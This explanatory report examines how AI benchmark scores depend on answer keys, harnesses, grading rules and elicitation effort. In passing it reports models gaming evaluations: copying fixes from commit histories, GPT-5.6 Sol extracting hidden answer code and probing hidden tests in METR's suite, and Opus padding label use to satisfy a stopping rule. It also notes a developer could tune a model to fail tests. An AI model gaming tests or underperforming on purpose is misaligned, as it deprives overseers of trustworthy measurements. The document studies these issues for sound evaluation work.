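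According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' commit histories, the records of past changes to the code.

### Wrong answers in FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of research-level maths problems with short answers that software can check. It originally had 300 problems in Tiers 1–3 and 50 harder ones in Tier 4. In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. A later human review raised the figure to 42%. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* lists 135 corrected problems and 12 removed ones.

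Scores on the corrected version were higher across the board, but the ranking of models was similar, as Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reported. A simple model shows why. If a share *e* of the answers in the key are wrong, and a model would solve a share *s* of the problems under a correct key, its recorded score is about

$$(1-e)\,s$$

With *e* = 0.42, a model that should score 87% gets about 50%, and one that should score 60% gets about 35%. Their order stays the same, but the gap falls from 27 points to 15. This assumes that every error makes a correct answer fail and that the errors are spread evenly over easy and hard problems. Neither assumption is likely to be exactly true, so the real effect was probably smaller. After the correction, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1–3 and 88% on Tier 4, so the models' mathematics accounted for only part of the missing points.

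The private set of Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* had only 48 problems, so a fault in one could change a model's score by about two percentage points. The benchmark's changelog describes faults in two problems in January 2026. One problem had a faulty grader, so Epoch AI regraded the saved answers, and five set-ups of OpenAI models gained credit. The other had faulty wording, so Epoch AI had to run the models again, and two of those five set-ups also solved the corrected version.

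### Two harnesses, two scores

ARC-AGI-3 is a benchmark of small puzzle games that come without instructions. A player has to discover the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions the model takes with a human baseline.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the official harness, which discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and kept only a record of its moves and some brief notes. Once the history passed 175,000 characters, the harness also deleted the oldest messages. The model therefore had to work out the game again at each step, with less and less of its history available.

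The researchers kept the model's reasoning between actions and replaced deletion with compaction, which summarises the model's history when it gets too long. GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public set of games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, with a sixth of the output tokens. The researchers did not publish separate scores for the two changes. OpenAI also has an interest in high scores, but ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, later found a large effect with a newer model on private games.

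ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports results under two harnesses. The Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes, while the Provider Adapter keeps the hidden reasoning and uses compaction. The table shows the score at each reasoning-effort setting and the total cost to the nearest thousand dollars.

| Reasoning effort | Score, Standard harness | Score, Provider Adapter | Cost, Standard harness | Cost, Provider Adapter |
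|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | $26,000 | $17,000 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | $37,000 | $18,000 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | $41,000 | $19,000 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | $48,000 | $19,000 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | $38,000 | $21,000 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | $50,000 | $23,000 |

The two headline scores come from different effort settings, but the gap is nearly as large at maximum effort, where the model scores 62.7% with the Standard harness and 98.6% with the Provider Adapter. With the Provider Adapter, effort hardly affects the score, and even with reasoning switched off the model does far better than at any effort setting with the Standard harness. Oddly, with the Standard harness, the model does better with no reasoning than with low reasoning. Perhaps it writes more of its thinking into its visible notes when it has no hidden reasoning, and those notes are kept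 for the next step.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, so its 62.7% is the figure to compare with other models' scores. The Provider Adapter is closer to how OpenAI's own products run the model, so its 99.9% is the better estimate of what Astra can do. The higher score doesn't come from extra tools such as a code interpreter. ARC Prize also tested Astra in a harness that let it write and run programs, and attributes those results to the model and its tools together.

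News reports often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores come from different harnesses and that TNW's own coverage made the same comparison. The comparable scores, 62.7% and 7.8%, still show a very large improvement.

ARC Prize says that people can solve all of its games, but OpenAI estimates from ARC Prize's records that the average human tester scored 48%. Both can be true because people who finish a game lose points for extra actions, and a game counts as solvable by humans even if many people fail it. So a model that scores 48% may be playing about as well as a typical person.

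### Different software and failed requests

The scaffold (the prompts and tools around a model) often affects scores on tasks that take many steps. Epoch AI reports that switching scaffolds changes SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, an open model from Moonshot AI. Using the same scaffold for every model makes their scores easier to compare, but a scaffold built for one model gives a better idea of its best performance.

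The connection to the model can also affect its score. The AI company MiniMax reports a 23-percentage-point difference on a customer-service benchmark between its own interface and a widely used standard one. Epoch AI found that a service relaying requests to one company hosting gpt-oss did not pass on the reasoning-effort setting. The model therefore performed the same at all three levels, and a tester could have concluded that more reasoning didn't help.

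Some questions are scored zero because the request never produced an answer. When Epoch AI compared hosting companies, it retried failed requests up to three times and then marked them wrong, so companies that limited the number of requests had much lower scores. Epoch AI normally fixes such errors before publishing a result, but it has made exceptions. xAI's Grok 4 scored 2% on the old version of FrontierMath Tier 4, and 8 of its 48 attempts had connection errors.

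Those eight errors probably had little effect on Grok 4's score. If they caused all eight attempts to fail, Grok 4 solved one of the other 40, or 2.5%. Each lost attempt lowers a score more when the model succeeds more often. Epoch AI marked 21 of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 290 attempts as wrong because of errors, and the model scored 10%. Excluding those attempts would raise its score to about 11%, assuming the errors struck at random.

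Testers sometimes can't say which difference in set-up matters. Epoch AI says its old FrontierMath results may have differed from OpenAI's because OpenAI used a stronger scaffold, more computation, or a different selection of problems (180 against 290). Without runs that change one of these at a time, a reader can't tell how much each contributed.

### Three time horizons for one model

METR (2026) measures a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take on tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had evaluated on its harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. In others, its trial submissions included code designed to reveal the hidden tests.

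METR worked out the time horizon under three rules:

| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The estimates differ so much because the suite has very few long tasks. The Decoder reports that only 5 of the suite's 228 tasks are meant to take 16 hours or more. METR fits a curve of success against task length and finds the length at which it crosses 50%. If the model succeeds on most of the longest tasks, the curve crosses 50% at a length beyond them, where there is no data. Changing the results of a few long tasks can then move the estimate by hundreds of hours.

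None of the rules measures the model's ability directly. Counting cheating as failure may give too low a figure, because the model might also have been able to solve the task honestly. Counting it as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Leaving the attempts out assumes they resemble the others, the same assumption that caused trouble with badly formatted answers in the previous section. Here, leaving them out also removed all the data for several of the most informative long tasks.

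METR considers none of the three figures robust. It used other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models on software and research tasks. METR notes that the wording of prompts and task instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so the 11.3-hour figure may partly reflect the wording METR used.

Benchmarks of long computer tasks also need a rule for scoring unfinished work. An agent that completes eight of the ten steps in every task scores 0% if the tester counts only finished tasks and 80% if the tester counts finished steps.

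### No credit for "I don't know"

Most benchmarks score "I don't know" the same as a wrong answer. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this encourages models to guess, since a guess with a 10% chance of being right scores 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" scores zero. They reviewed ten popular benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for abstaining.

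They propose telling the model how much a mistake will cost. A right answer earns 1 point, "I don't know" earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points, where *t* is a stated confidence threshold. A model that is right with probability *p* expects to gain

$$p-(1-p)\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is positive only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 50%, a mistake costs one point. With a threshold of 90%, it costs nine.

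The choice of scoring rule can reverse a comparison between models. In a post about the paper, OpenAI gave results for two of its models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older o4-mini answered 24% correctly and 75% wrongly, and abstained on 1%. GPT-5-thinking-mini answered 22% correctly and 26% wrongly, and abstained on 52%. On accuracy alone, o4-mini leads by two percentage points. If each correct answer gains a point and each wrong answer loses a point, GPT-5-thinking-mini scores −4 per 100 questions and o4-mini scores −51.

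Ordinary accuracy can also understate a cautious model's knowledge. If GPT-5-thinking-mini had guessed on the questions it skipped, it would probably have got some right. A tester can measure that knowledge by instructing the model to answer every question. To measure how well the model recognises the limits of its knowledge, the tester has to penalise mistakes and state the penalty in the prompt, because the model needs the penalty to work out when abstaining would score better than guessing.

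### The dispute over *The Illusion of Thinking*

In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple published what looked like evidence of a basic limit in reasoning models. They tested models on four puzzles that they could make gradually larger. One was the Tower of Hanoi, in which a player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, without placing a larger disc on a smaller one. The models had to list every move, and a simulator checked the list.

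Beyond a certain size, accuracy fell to zero on every puzzle. As the puzzles approached that size, the models also began to write less reasoning, although they had tokens left. The researchers concluded that the models' reasoning collapsed when problems became complex enough.

Alex Lawsen replied to *The Illusion of Thinking* with *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), which he later said had started as a joke and contained mistakes. Its first main objection is that long solutions don't fit within the output limit, and that models sometimes stopped deliberately because the list of moves was getting too long. Its second is that some puzzles have no solution. In the river-crossing puzzle, pairs of people have to cross in a small boat, with rules about who may be together. This is impossible with six or more pairs and a boat that holds three, but the study still counted the models'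 answers as failures.

The objection about impossible puzzles is right for the cases it covers, since a zero on an unsolvable puzzle doesn't measure the model's ability. The objection about length explains less of the failure. Solving the Tower of Hanoi with *n* discs takes at least 2<sup>*n*</sup> − 1 moves. At about ten tokens a move, listing them takes roughly 10,000 tokens for 10 discs, 41,000 for 12 and 82,000 for 13. The study allowed up to 64,000 tokens, so the limit alone guarantees failure only from 13 discs upwards, but accuracy had already collapsed at around 10. However, reasoning uses tokens too, so a model that works through all the moves before listing them could run out sooner.

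All-or-nothing grading also makes the collapse steeper, as it does for any long answer. If a model gets each move right 99.9% of the time, with independent errors, it solves 88% of puzzles with 7 discs, 36% with 10 and 1.7% with 12. But a constant error rate doesn't explain why the models reasoned less on harder puzzles.

Lawsen also asked models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 discs, and reported that they did well. This shows that they knew the method, a standard exercise in programming courses, but not that they could carry out thousands of steps without a mistake, which is what the original test measured.

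*Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (Dellibarda Varela et al., 2025), a later re-test, supports a position between the two. It asked models for the Tower of Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, so that no single answer had to be long, and they still failed at around eight discs. But they succeeded on solvable versions of the river-crossing puzzle with more than 100 pairs. The Tower of Hanoi failures were thus at least partly real, while the most striking river-crossing failures occurred because the puzzles were unsolvable. All these tests used models from 2025 or earlier, so they don't show where current models fail.

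### What papers leave out

Readers can't notice a problem with a harness or setting that a paper doesn't describe. Gringras and Salahshoor (2026), in *Frontier Lag*, measured how often papers describe them. The study first appeared in May 2026, and the figures here come from its September revision. They searched for papers that test named language models on tasks in medicine, law, coding, education and science, and found 18,574. They used a language model to read the abstracts and the full text of the 4,766 papers for which they could get it.

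| Detail | Share of full texts that report it |
|---|---|
| How the researchers prompted the model | 71.9% |
| Whether reasoning was on or off | 21.2% |
| Date of the test | 18.4% |
| Whether the model had tools | 5.6% |
| Every set-up detail that applies | 1.2% |

The rows for reasoning and tools cover only models that have those features. The share of papers that gave every applicable set-up detail rose slowly, from 0.6% in 2023 to 3.0% in 2026. The test date appears in 28% of medical papers but only 5% of coding papers. It matters because companies change the models behind their services without changing the name.

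Some papers don't identify the model they tested. Gringras and Salahshoor classed the best model tested as GPT-3.5 or older in 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, but only 174 of those 810 named GPT-3.5 or GPT-3. Most of the rest said "ChatGPT", which the researchers counted as GPT-3.5 by default. This is a guess, because by 2025 the name covered much stronger models.

This missing information also makes it hard to say how outdated the tested models are. Gringras and Salahshoor compared each paper's best model with the strongest one available at the time of the test, using Epoch AI's index of model capability. The median gap was 10.45 points, about a third more than the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. But when a paper gave no date, they usually assumed the test took place 180 days before publication. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and a model on the index, the median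 gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may also choose newer models, so the true figure for all papers could lie between the two.

Gringras and Salahshoor estimate that 52.5% of abstracts draw conclusions about AI in general rather than only about the model tested. This makes it matter more when that model is old or poorly described. The two researchers did not rerun any of the tests, so they can't say how many of those conclusions would change with a newer model or a better set-up.

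One illustration of the possible effect uses SWE-bench Verified, where nine successive downgrades lower a score from 80.8% to 9.9%. This drop is a poor measure of how much elicitation matters, because six of the nine steps are estimates based on other comparisons and several also replace the model with an older one.

Papers in leading journals report basic details better but still omit much of what a reader would need to repeat a test. Gringras and Salahshoor cite a review by Ko and colleagues (2025) of 159 medical papers in highly ranked journals. Of these papers, 96.9% gave the model version, 49.1% gave the exact prompt, and only 15.1% explained how they handled variation in a model's answers to the same question.

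## How to test whether a score is capped by its readout

A tester can find many readout problems without running the model again, by checking the grader on answers known to be right and sorting the saved failures. Changing the format, raising the budget and reading transcripts take more work, but they catch problems that don't show up in the saved scores. The tests below are ordered roughly from least to most work. A weak model can produce most of the same symptoms as a bad readout, so each result needs a check for other explanations.

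### Grade answers known to be right

The easiest test doesn't need a model. The tester runs every reference answer through the extractor and grader, first as written in the answer key, then reworded, reformatted and placed in a typical closing sentence. All of these answers are correct, so any rejection is a fault in the readout.

*Where the Verifier Fails* (Xin, 2026) tested the grading step alone by rewriting answers in ways that couldn't change their mathematical meaning. Each grader faced only the kinds of rewriting it is supposed to handle.

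| Grader | Right answers accepted |
|---|---|
| Text clean-up and comparison, from the DeepSeek-Math project | 95.2% |
| Text, then numerical, then algebraic comparison | 87.3% |
| Math-Verify, default settings | 79.9% |
| Math-Verify, set to read plain expressions | 53.8% |

Spaces, line breaks and punctuation caused 93.0% of the failures under Math-Verify's default settings. Even a full stop after the answer could cause one. The grader in the second row never rejected a right answer, but it returned no verdict on 12.7% of them, so a tester who logs crashes as rejections would look for the wrong bug.

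Models don't write every variant equally often, so an acceptance rate of 80% doesn't mean that a model has lost 20% of its score. The tester still has to count how many saved failures have a form that the grader rejects.

The test also needs wrong and empty answers, because otherwise a grader that accepts everything would pass. *When Is Proof-Step Verification Worth Its Cost?* (2026) checked a language-model grader on 473 constructed cases, including reworded answers and whole numbers off by one. The grader made three errors, all on empty answers. *Scientific Agents* (2026) tested rules for grading biology problems, which accepted 16 of 17 correct answers. They missed the other one because the software reads only the first number in a response.

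### Sort the failures already on file

The next step is to count, for each model and prompt, how many failures are truncated answers, parse failures or refusals. A cap is likely if these make up a large share of the failures, or a much larger share for one model than for another.

The tester should count how many of the failed answers were truncated, not how many of all answers were, because a truncated answer can still be right. In Verma's runs with a 256-token limit, the score was higher than the share of answers that finished, so at least 18% of the truncated answers must have been marked correct, presumably because the model had already given its answer and kept writing.

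Difficulty can also cause truncation. *The Coupling Tax* (2026) reports that, with a limit of 512 tokens on GSM8K, a model was right 99.0% of the time when it finished its answer and 31.8% of the time when it was cut off. Models tend to write more on harder questions, and some answers run long because the model can't solve the problem, so the truncated answers may not have reached 99% with a higher limit.

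Refusals are just as ambiguous, because a model may refuse a question that it could answer.

### Count distinct values and ties

For numeric outputs, the tester counts how many different values the model uses, how many are round, and how often two items get the same value. If a model used every whole number from 0 to 100 equally often, about 21% of its answers would be multiples of 5. A much higher share indicates heaping, which the models described earlier clearly show.

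Heaping alone may cost very little, so ties are more informative. If a judge gives value *i* to a share *f<sub>i</sub>* of the answers, two answers picked at random tie with probability

$$T=\sum_i f_i^2$$

If one answer in each pair is better and a tie earns half credit, a judge that ties on a fraction *T* of pairs can't have an accuracy above 1 − *T*/2. In the experiment with thirteen scales, GPT-5-mini gave full marks to 78.9% of answers on the 0 to 5 scale, so at least 62% of random pairs would tie and its accuracy on those pairs couldn't exceed 69%.

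Ties between a judge's printed ratings limit its measured accuracy only if one of the tied answers is better and the judge can tell which. To check, the tester can break the ties with token probabilities or repeated samples. If this picks the better answer clearly more than half the time, the judge could distinguish some of the answers that its printed ratings tied.

### Disturb the forecasts and rescore them

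A tester who has a set of forecasts with known outcomes can also check whether the digits carry information. The simplest way is to round the forecasts and rescore them. In a small set, however, rounding can improve the score by luck, for example when 75% becomes 80% and the event happens, so the score may rise and fall as the rounding gets coarser. Very coarse rounding also moves every forecast to 50%, which improves the score of a forecaster who does worse than chance.

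Random noise avoids both problems under the logarithmic score. The tester converts each forecast *p* to log-odds, *x* = ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)), adds a random number *ε* that averages zero, converts the result back to a probability and scores it. Log-odds suit this because moving from 96% to 99.99% changes the claim much more than moving from 51% to 55%. The tester averages the score over many draws and raises the noise until the average worsens by a chosen amount. The more noise this takes, the less precise the forecasts supposedly are.

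The average score always gets worse as the noise grows, which is the main argument for the method. Unfortunately, it gets worse whether or not the forecasts are any good. If *y* is 1 when the event happens and 0 when it doesn't, the logarithmic loss is

$$\ln(1+e^{x})-yx$$

Because *ε* averages zero, the noise leaves the average of *yx* unchanged. The expected rise in the loss is therefore

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\ln(1+e^{x+\varepsilon})\right]-\ln(1+e^{x})\approx\tfrac12\operatorname{Var}(\varepsilon)\,p(1-p)$$

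The expected rise no longer depends on the outcome *y*, so replacing every outcome with a coin toss would not change it. This version of the test therefore measures only how close the forecasts are to 0 or 1.

Outcomes do matter under the Brier score, but adding noise can then improve forecasts that are worse than chance, and rounding has the same fault. The answer also depends on how much worsening the tester tolerates. If one person forecasts 32.7% after counting the marbles in an urn and another makes up the same number, no calculation on forecasts and outcomes can distinguish the two.

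Shuffling seems to be a better test. The tester takes all the forecasts of 60% and 70%, say, and reassigns them at random among the same questions. The set of numbers stays the same, so the score can change only because of the link between forecasts and outcomes. On average, the Brier score rises by

$$2\operatorname{Cov}(p,y)$$

which is zero if the events given 70% happen no more often than those given 60%. In that case the model already writes finer numbers than it can use, and a finer scale probably wouldn't help. If the score does get worse, neighbouring values carry real information, and the model may have still finer distinctions that it doesn't write down. The test needs a lot of data. Even if the events happen at exactly the stated rates, an 80% chance of detecting the difference takes about 350 questions at each value.

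### Change only the format

To find out whether the requested format changed how the model worked, the tester has to run the same items in two formats and apply the paired test, because saved outputs can't show this. A cap is likely if many more items fail only in the required format than only in the other.

Everything except the readout has to stay the same, including details that seem harmless. When Verma put the same five solved examples into a prompt in five different orders, Qwen3-8B's score on 1,000 MMLU questions ranged from 35.8% to 69.8%. The software that runs the model can also change the results. In another of Verma's experiments, switching between two implementations of the same calculation changed the text of 55.1% of answers to 256 arithmetic problems, compared with under 1% when the same set-up ran again. The score moved from 90.2% to 92.6%, or about six problems.

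It helps to run the original format twice. If 12 items change between two identical runs, 12 changes between formats are no evidence of a format effect.

### Raise the budget

If the score is still rising at the largest token limit tested, that limit is lowering the score. In Verma's arithmetic tests, the score stopped rising at about 1,024 tokens. Raising the limit from there to 4,096 changed 7 of 1,319 final answers, with one going from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. Most answers ended well before the limit, so the average length grew only from 290 to 293 tokens. A generous limit therefore adds few tokens on a task like this.

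On some tasks, the score does not plateau at any token budget the tester can reach. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor et al., 2026) cites tests in which hacking agents' performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens, across several orders of magnitude. A single score on such a task is a lower bound on capability, and a tester should report the token budget with it.

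If an agent can check its guesses against the grader, its score may also rise with a larger budget just because it can make more guesses. A flat score doesn't rule out a cap either, since some agents submit their first attempt with most of the budget unused.

### Read a sample of the failures

Reading transcripts takes the most human time, but it is the only test here that can find a problem nobody thought to count. In its guidelines for getting the best performance from a model, METR sorts failures into three groups:

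- Spurious failures have little to do with ability, and a small fix removes them on almost any task. Examples are refusals, broken tools, faulty scoring and a prompt that cuts off the instructions.
- Real failures have no obvious fix, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult technical idea.
- Trade-offs have an easy fix for one kind of task that might do harm on another.

METR gives practical signs that a failure is spurious and comes from a model's habits. An attentive person without expert knowledge can spot and correct it, and it recurs, mostly in the same direction. If a model always assumes tasks are easier than they are, it has a bad habit, but if it misjudges difficulty in both directions, it probably has a real weakness.

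A truncated answer is spurious if the tester set the wrong limit, a trade-off if the model used its budget on careful checking, and real if the model can't judge how much work different approaches will take. METR calls its advice "reasoned guesses" and hasn't confirmed by experiment that these three groups behave as expected.

Kirgis and colleagues applied this kind of reading to τ-Bench Airline, in which agents handle simulated customer requests under an airline's rules. They found faults in 25 of the 50 tasks. Nine had answer keys that conflicted with the airline's policy, eight had ambiguous instructions, and eight had errors in the database or grading. Removing those tasks raised the share of tasks that an agent solved in all five attempts, averaged over 13 agents, from 20.8% to 40.0%.

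Those figures imply that the agents passed only about 1.6% of the faulty tasks, so removing those tasks was bound to nearly double the score. The search also started from tasks that almost every agent failed. The 40.0% is probably a fairer estimate of how reliably the agents handle sound tasks, but it doesn't show that they could do the 25 faulty tasks if repaired.

Language models can do much of the transcript reading. Kirgis and colleagues gave two models the transcripts without the recorded results, asked whether each answer deserved credit, and checked every flagged task by hand. They recommend comparing the models' labels with human labels on transcripts that were not used to write the instructions.

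A small sample can miss a rare problem. If a tester reads 30 randomly chosen failures and finds none spurious, up to about 10% of the failures could still be spurious, by the 3/*n* rule from earlier.

Successful runs need to be read as well as failed ones. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) found that the official software for one customer-service benchmark had included actual test questions among an agent's solved examples. The researchers discovered this only after finishing their tests of the agent.

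### A worked diagnosis

In an invented example, a model answers 100 questions in ordinary text and gets 62 right. The tester reads all 38 failures and finds 9 truncated answers, 5 answers the software couldn't parse, 6 questions with faulty answer keys, and 18 real errors.

Adding the 20 suspect items back and reporting 82% would assume that the model would have got all of them right, but it got only 62 of the other 80 (77.5%). At that rate, the 20 items would add between 15 and 16 points. The truncated items are probably harder than average, so they would likely add less.

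When the answer key is wrong, the model's answer may be wrong too. Rule-based graders mostly err by rejecting correct answers, but most of the answers they reject are still wrong. *Checking the Checkers* cites an audit of 226,000 rejected responses, of which 38.5% were correct.

So the tester has to settle each group separately:

| Failures | What the tester does | Right afterwards |
|---|---|---|
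| 9 truncated | Runs them again with a higher limit | 5 |
| 5 unparsed | Regrades the saved text | 3 |
| 6 with faulty keys | Corrects the keys and regrades | 4 |
| 18 real errors | Leaves them as failures | 0 |

This adds 12 points, bringing the score to 74%. If the model samples its answers at random, continuing each truncated answer from where it stopped would be better than starting again, because a fresh attempt gives the model a second chance at a question it may have been getting wrong.

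The 62 passes need the same treatment. Someone should check and correct the keys for all 100 questions without seeing the model's answers, then regrade everything. A new extractor can also misread answers that the old one read correctly. When Karmakar and Chatterjee repaired their scoring of 500 school science questions, each model lost credit for up to 14 answers that had counted as right, although its overall score rose greatly. If regrading removes one pass here, the final score is 73%, and the readout was hiding 11 points instead of 20.

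METR's guidelines would allow a tester to count spurious failures as successes, which could justify reporting 82%. The guidelines are for judging how dangerous a model might become with a moderate amount of extra work, where overestimating is safer than underestimating. The 73% figure is better for comparing two models.

#### The paired test

Suppose the tester reruns the same 100 questions with the same answer keys and length limit, but requires answers in JSON. Of the 62 items that were right, 30 are now wrong, and 2 of the 38 that were wrong are now right, so the score falls from 62% to 34%.

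The 68 unchanged items drop out. With *b* = 30 and *c* = 2, the statistic is

$$\chi^2=\frac{(|30-2|-1)^2}{30+2}=\frac{729}{32}\approx22.8$$

which is far above the 3.84 needed for significance. If the format made no difference, a split this lopsided would turn up about once in four million tries.

The standard error of the 28-point drop is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}=\frac{1}{100}\sqrt{32-\frac{784}{100}}\approx0.049$$

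or about 5 points, so the true loss on questions like these is probably between 18 and 38 points. Treating the two runs as separate samples would give a standard error of nearly 7 points, because it ignores the fact that the questions were the same.

The test shows that changing the format lowered the score, but not how. If 25 of the 30 new failures hit the length limit, the tester should raise the limit before concluding that JSON made the model reason worse. If the answers are complete but their arithmetic is wrong, a better grader won't recover the points, and the tester should next try letting the model reason in ordinary text before it writes the JSON.

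## Elicitation experiments on ordinary models

Extra effort can raise a model's score a lot or not at all. On one set of hacking tasks, leading models could reliably complete tasks that take humans about 2 hours when limited to 2.5 million tokens per task, and about 14 hours when the limit was raised to 50 million. On a programming benchmark, nearly doubling an already large token limit added 0.3 percentage points to the score. The effects of changing prompts and software vary just as much, and some of the largest gains are useful only if someone can pick out the right answer from many wrong ones.

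### What testers are trying to measure

The *elicitation gap* is how much better a model could have scored if testers had drawn out its abilities more fully. Under METR's guidelines, testers judge the gap against the score the model could reach with a plausible amount of further work, such as better prompts, better tools or some extra training. The guidelines give three reasons for setting this target above the model's performance as delivered. Someone who steals the model's weights can retrain it. Users of a public model will try many different approaches. Finally, a developer could have adjusted the model to fail the particular test while keeping most of the underlying ability.

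Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) raise a similar concern in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. They describe using tests of dangerous capabilities to argue that a model can't cause severe harm, but warn that a developer's own failure to get harmful results isn't enough evidence, because a bad actor may put in much more effort.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) argues that testers have no principled way to tell whether they have got the best out of a model, since more training or a new scaffold could always make it succeed where it had failed. In the paper's cybersecurity example, earlier tests had underestimated a model. With a new scaffold from Project Naptime, a Google research project, the model exploited 71% of a set of software vulnerabilities in one attempt and all of them in several attempts.

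Testers therefore need a rule for when to stop. METR suggests fixing every spurious failure and then working through the other causes of failure on a set of practice tasks. Testers can stop when they have dealt with all the major causes, or with the five biggest if new kinds of failure keep appearing. They then declare that they know of no easy way to improve the result dramatically, and ideally a second team tries to prove them wrong. A more skilled team could follow the same rule and get a higher score, because the rule only limits how much effort testers make.

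### Worked examples and reasoning before the answer

In 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* reported one of the largest gains from a change of prompt. It gave PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, eight solved problems before each GSM8K question. PaLM solved 17.9% of the questions when the examples showed only the answers and 56.9% when they also showed the working.

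Both prompts showed PaLM what kind of answer to give, so familiarity with the format can't explain the difference. The examples that included working led PaLM to write out its own steps, which gave it more computation before it produced a number.

Most leading models now reason before answering without being asked, so testers can't expect to gain another 39 points by asking them to. The effect of reasoning now appears mainly in the points models lose to short token limits and rigid formats, as described earlier.

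### Prompts that change little

Rewording a prompt often has a much smaller effect. *Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (2025) tested 38 prompts on four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Most barely changed the accuracy of the models' forecasts. Telling a model to consider base rates (how often similar events have happened) helped slightly, but telling it to use Bayesian reasoning made its forecasts clearly worse.

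A likely reason is that a prompt can change how a model approaches a question but can't supply missing information about the event. The null result applies to small wording changes on one kind of task, so it doesn't rule out gains from giving a forecaster a search tool or more attempts.

### METR's experiment with GPT-4

In 2024, METR compared the gains from a developer's own training with those from an outside team's work on tools and prompts. It tested versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 on 195 tasks, including programming, repairing servers and answering questions using the web. Each agent could use up to 500,000 tokens per task, by which point its success rate had stopped rising.

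| Agent | Tasks solved |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 before post-training, simple scaffold | 5% ± 2 |
| GPT-4 from June 2023, simple scaffold | 30% ± 6 |
| GPT-4 from June 2023, METR's best scaffold | 38% ± 6 |

Post-training is further training that turns a model that only continues text into an assistant that follows instructions. OpenAI's post-training added 26 points before rounding, about as much as METR gained by replacing GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4 in its best scaffold.

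METR's own work added 8 points, but the gain was not statistically significant. Its best scaffold had tools for browsing, editing files and viewing images. At each step the model proposed eight actions, and a second model, trained on 8,947 human ratings, chose among them. METR tentatively concluded that it isn't easy to make a model dramatically more capable once its developer has trained it well for this kind of work.

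The experiment can't show that scaffolds are useless. If we treat the two results as independent, the gain could be anywhere from about zero to 16 points, given the margins of error. METR also had access only to OpenAI's limited fine-tuning service and didn't try some obvious methods, such as training the model on human demonstrations. Two popular open-source agents did noticeably worse than METR's simplest scaffold with the same model, so a poor scaffold can hide a model's ability.

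The 26-point gap may overstate how much post-training matters, because METR spent only a day or two looking for prompts that worked well with the version that lacked it. A longer search might have narrowed the gap. The experiment also doesn't show whether post-training revealed skills that GPT-4 already had or taught it new ones.

These results also come from 2023 models. Newer models work on a task for much longer, so software that manages their memory badly can lower their scores more, as GPT-6 Astra's two ARC-AGI-3 scores suggest.

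### Doubling a score on optimisation tasks

An experiment from June 2026 found larger gains on tasks in which a model improves its work step by step. Claude Opus 4.6 had to discover what a hidden judge liked in poems. It wrote instructions for a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which wrote the poems, and the judge scored them. Opus could request a limited number of these scores, called labels, and its result depended on the poems Haiku wrote from the final instructions. The best combination of prompt and scaffold roughly doubled the result at every label budget.

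Part of the gain came from telling the model that the judge's taste was learnable and that near-perfect scores were possible. With a budget of 1,000 labels, adding this statement alone raised GPT-5.5's normalised score from 0.133 to 0.412. Opus didn't use more labels when given the prompt, but it used about 1.3 times as many tokens and got more out of each label.

This shows that both models could do better than they did by default. But telling a model that a near-perfect solution exists also gives it a hint about the task, and nobody can honestly promise this for an open research problem. A long instruction to try really hard, with no information about the task, didn't help.

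The researchers also tried four ways to stop Opus from finishing early when it had 10,000 labels:

- The software rejected each final submission and told the model to work harder. In 13 of 15 runs, Opus eventually claimed that it had run out of useful ideas or reached a plateau, and on average it left more than half of its labels unused.
- The software told the model that it could finish only after using 95% of its labels. Opus then used up labels by scoring old instructions again in very large batches.
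- Whenever the model submitted, a fresh copy took over, with a summary and all the earlier results.
- The software condensed the model's history every 40,000 tokens.

The last two worked best, apparently because a shorter history made the model explore more. They doubled the score even with a budget of 1,000 labels, most of which Opus was already using, but they used about 2.4 times as many tokens.

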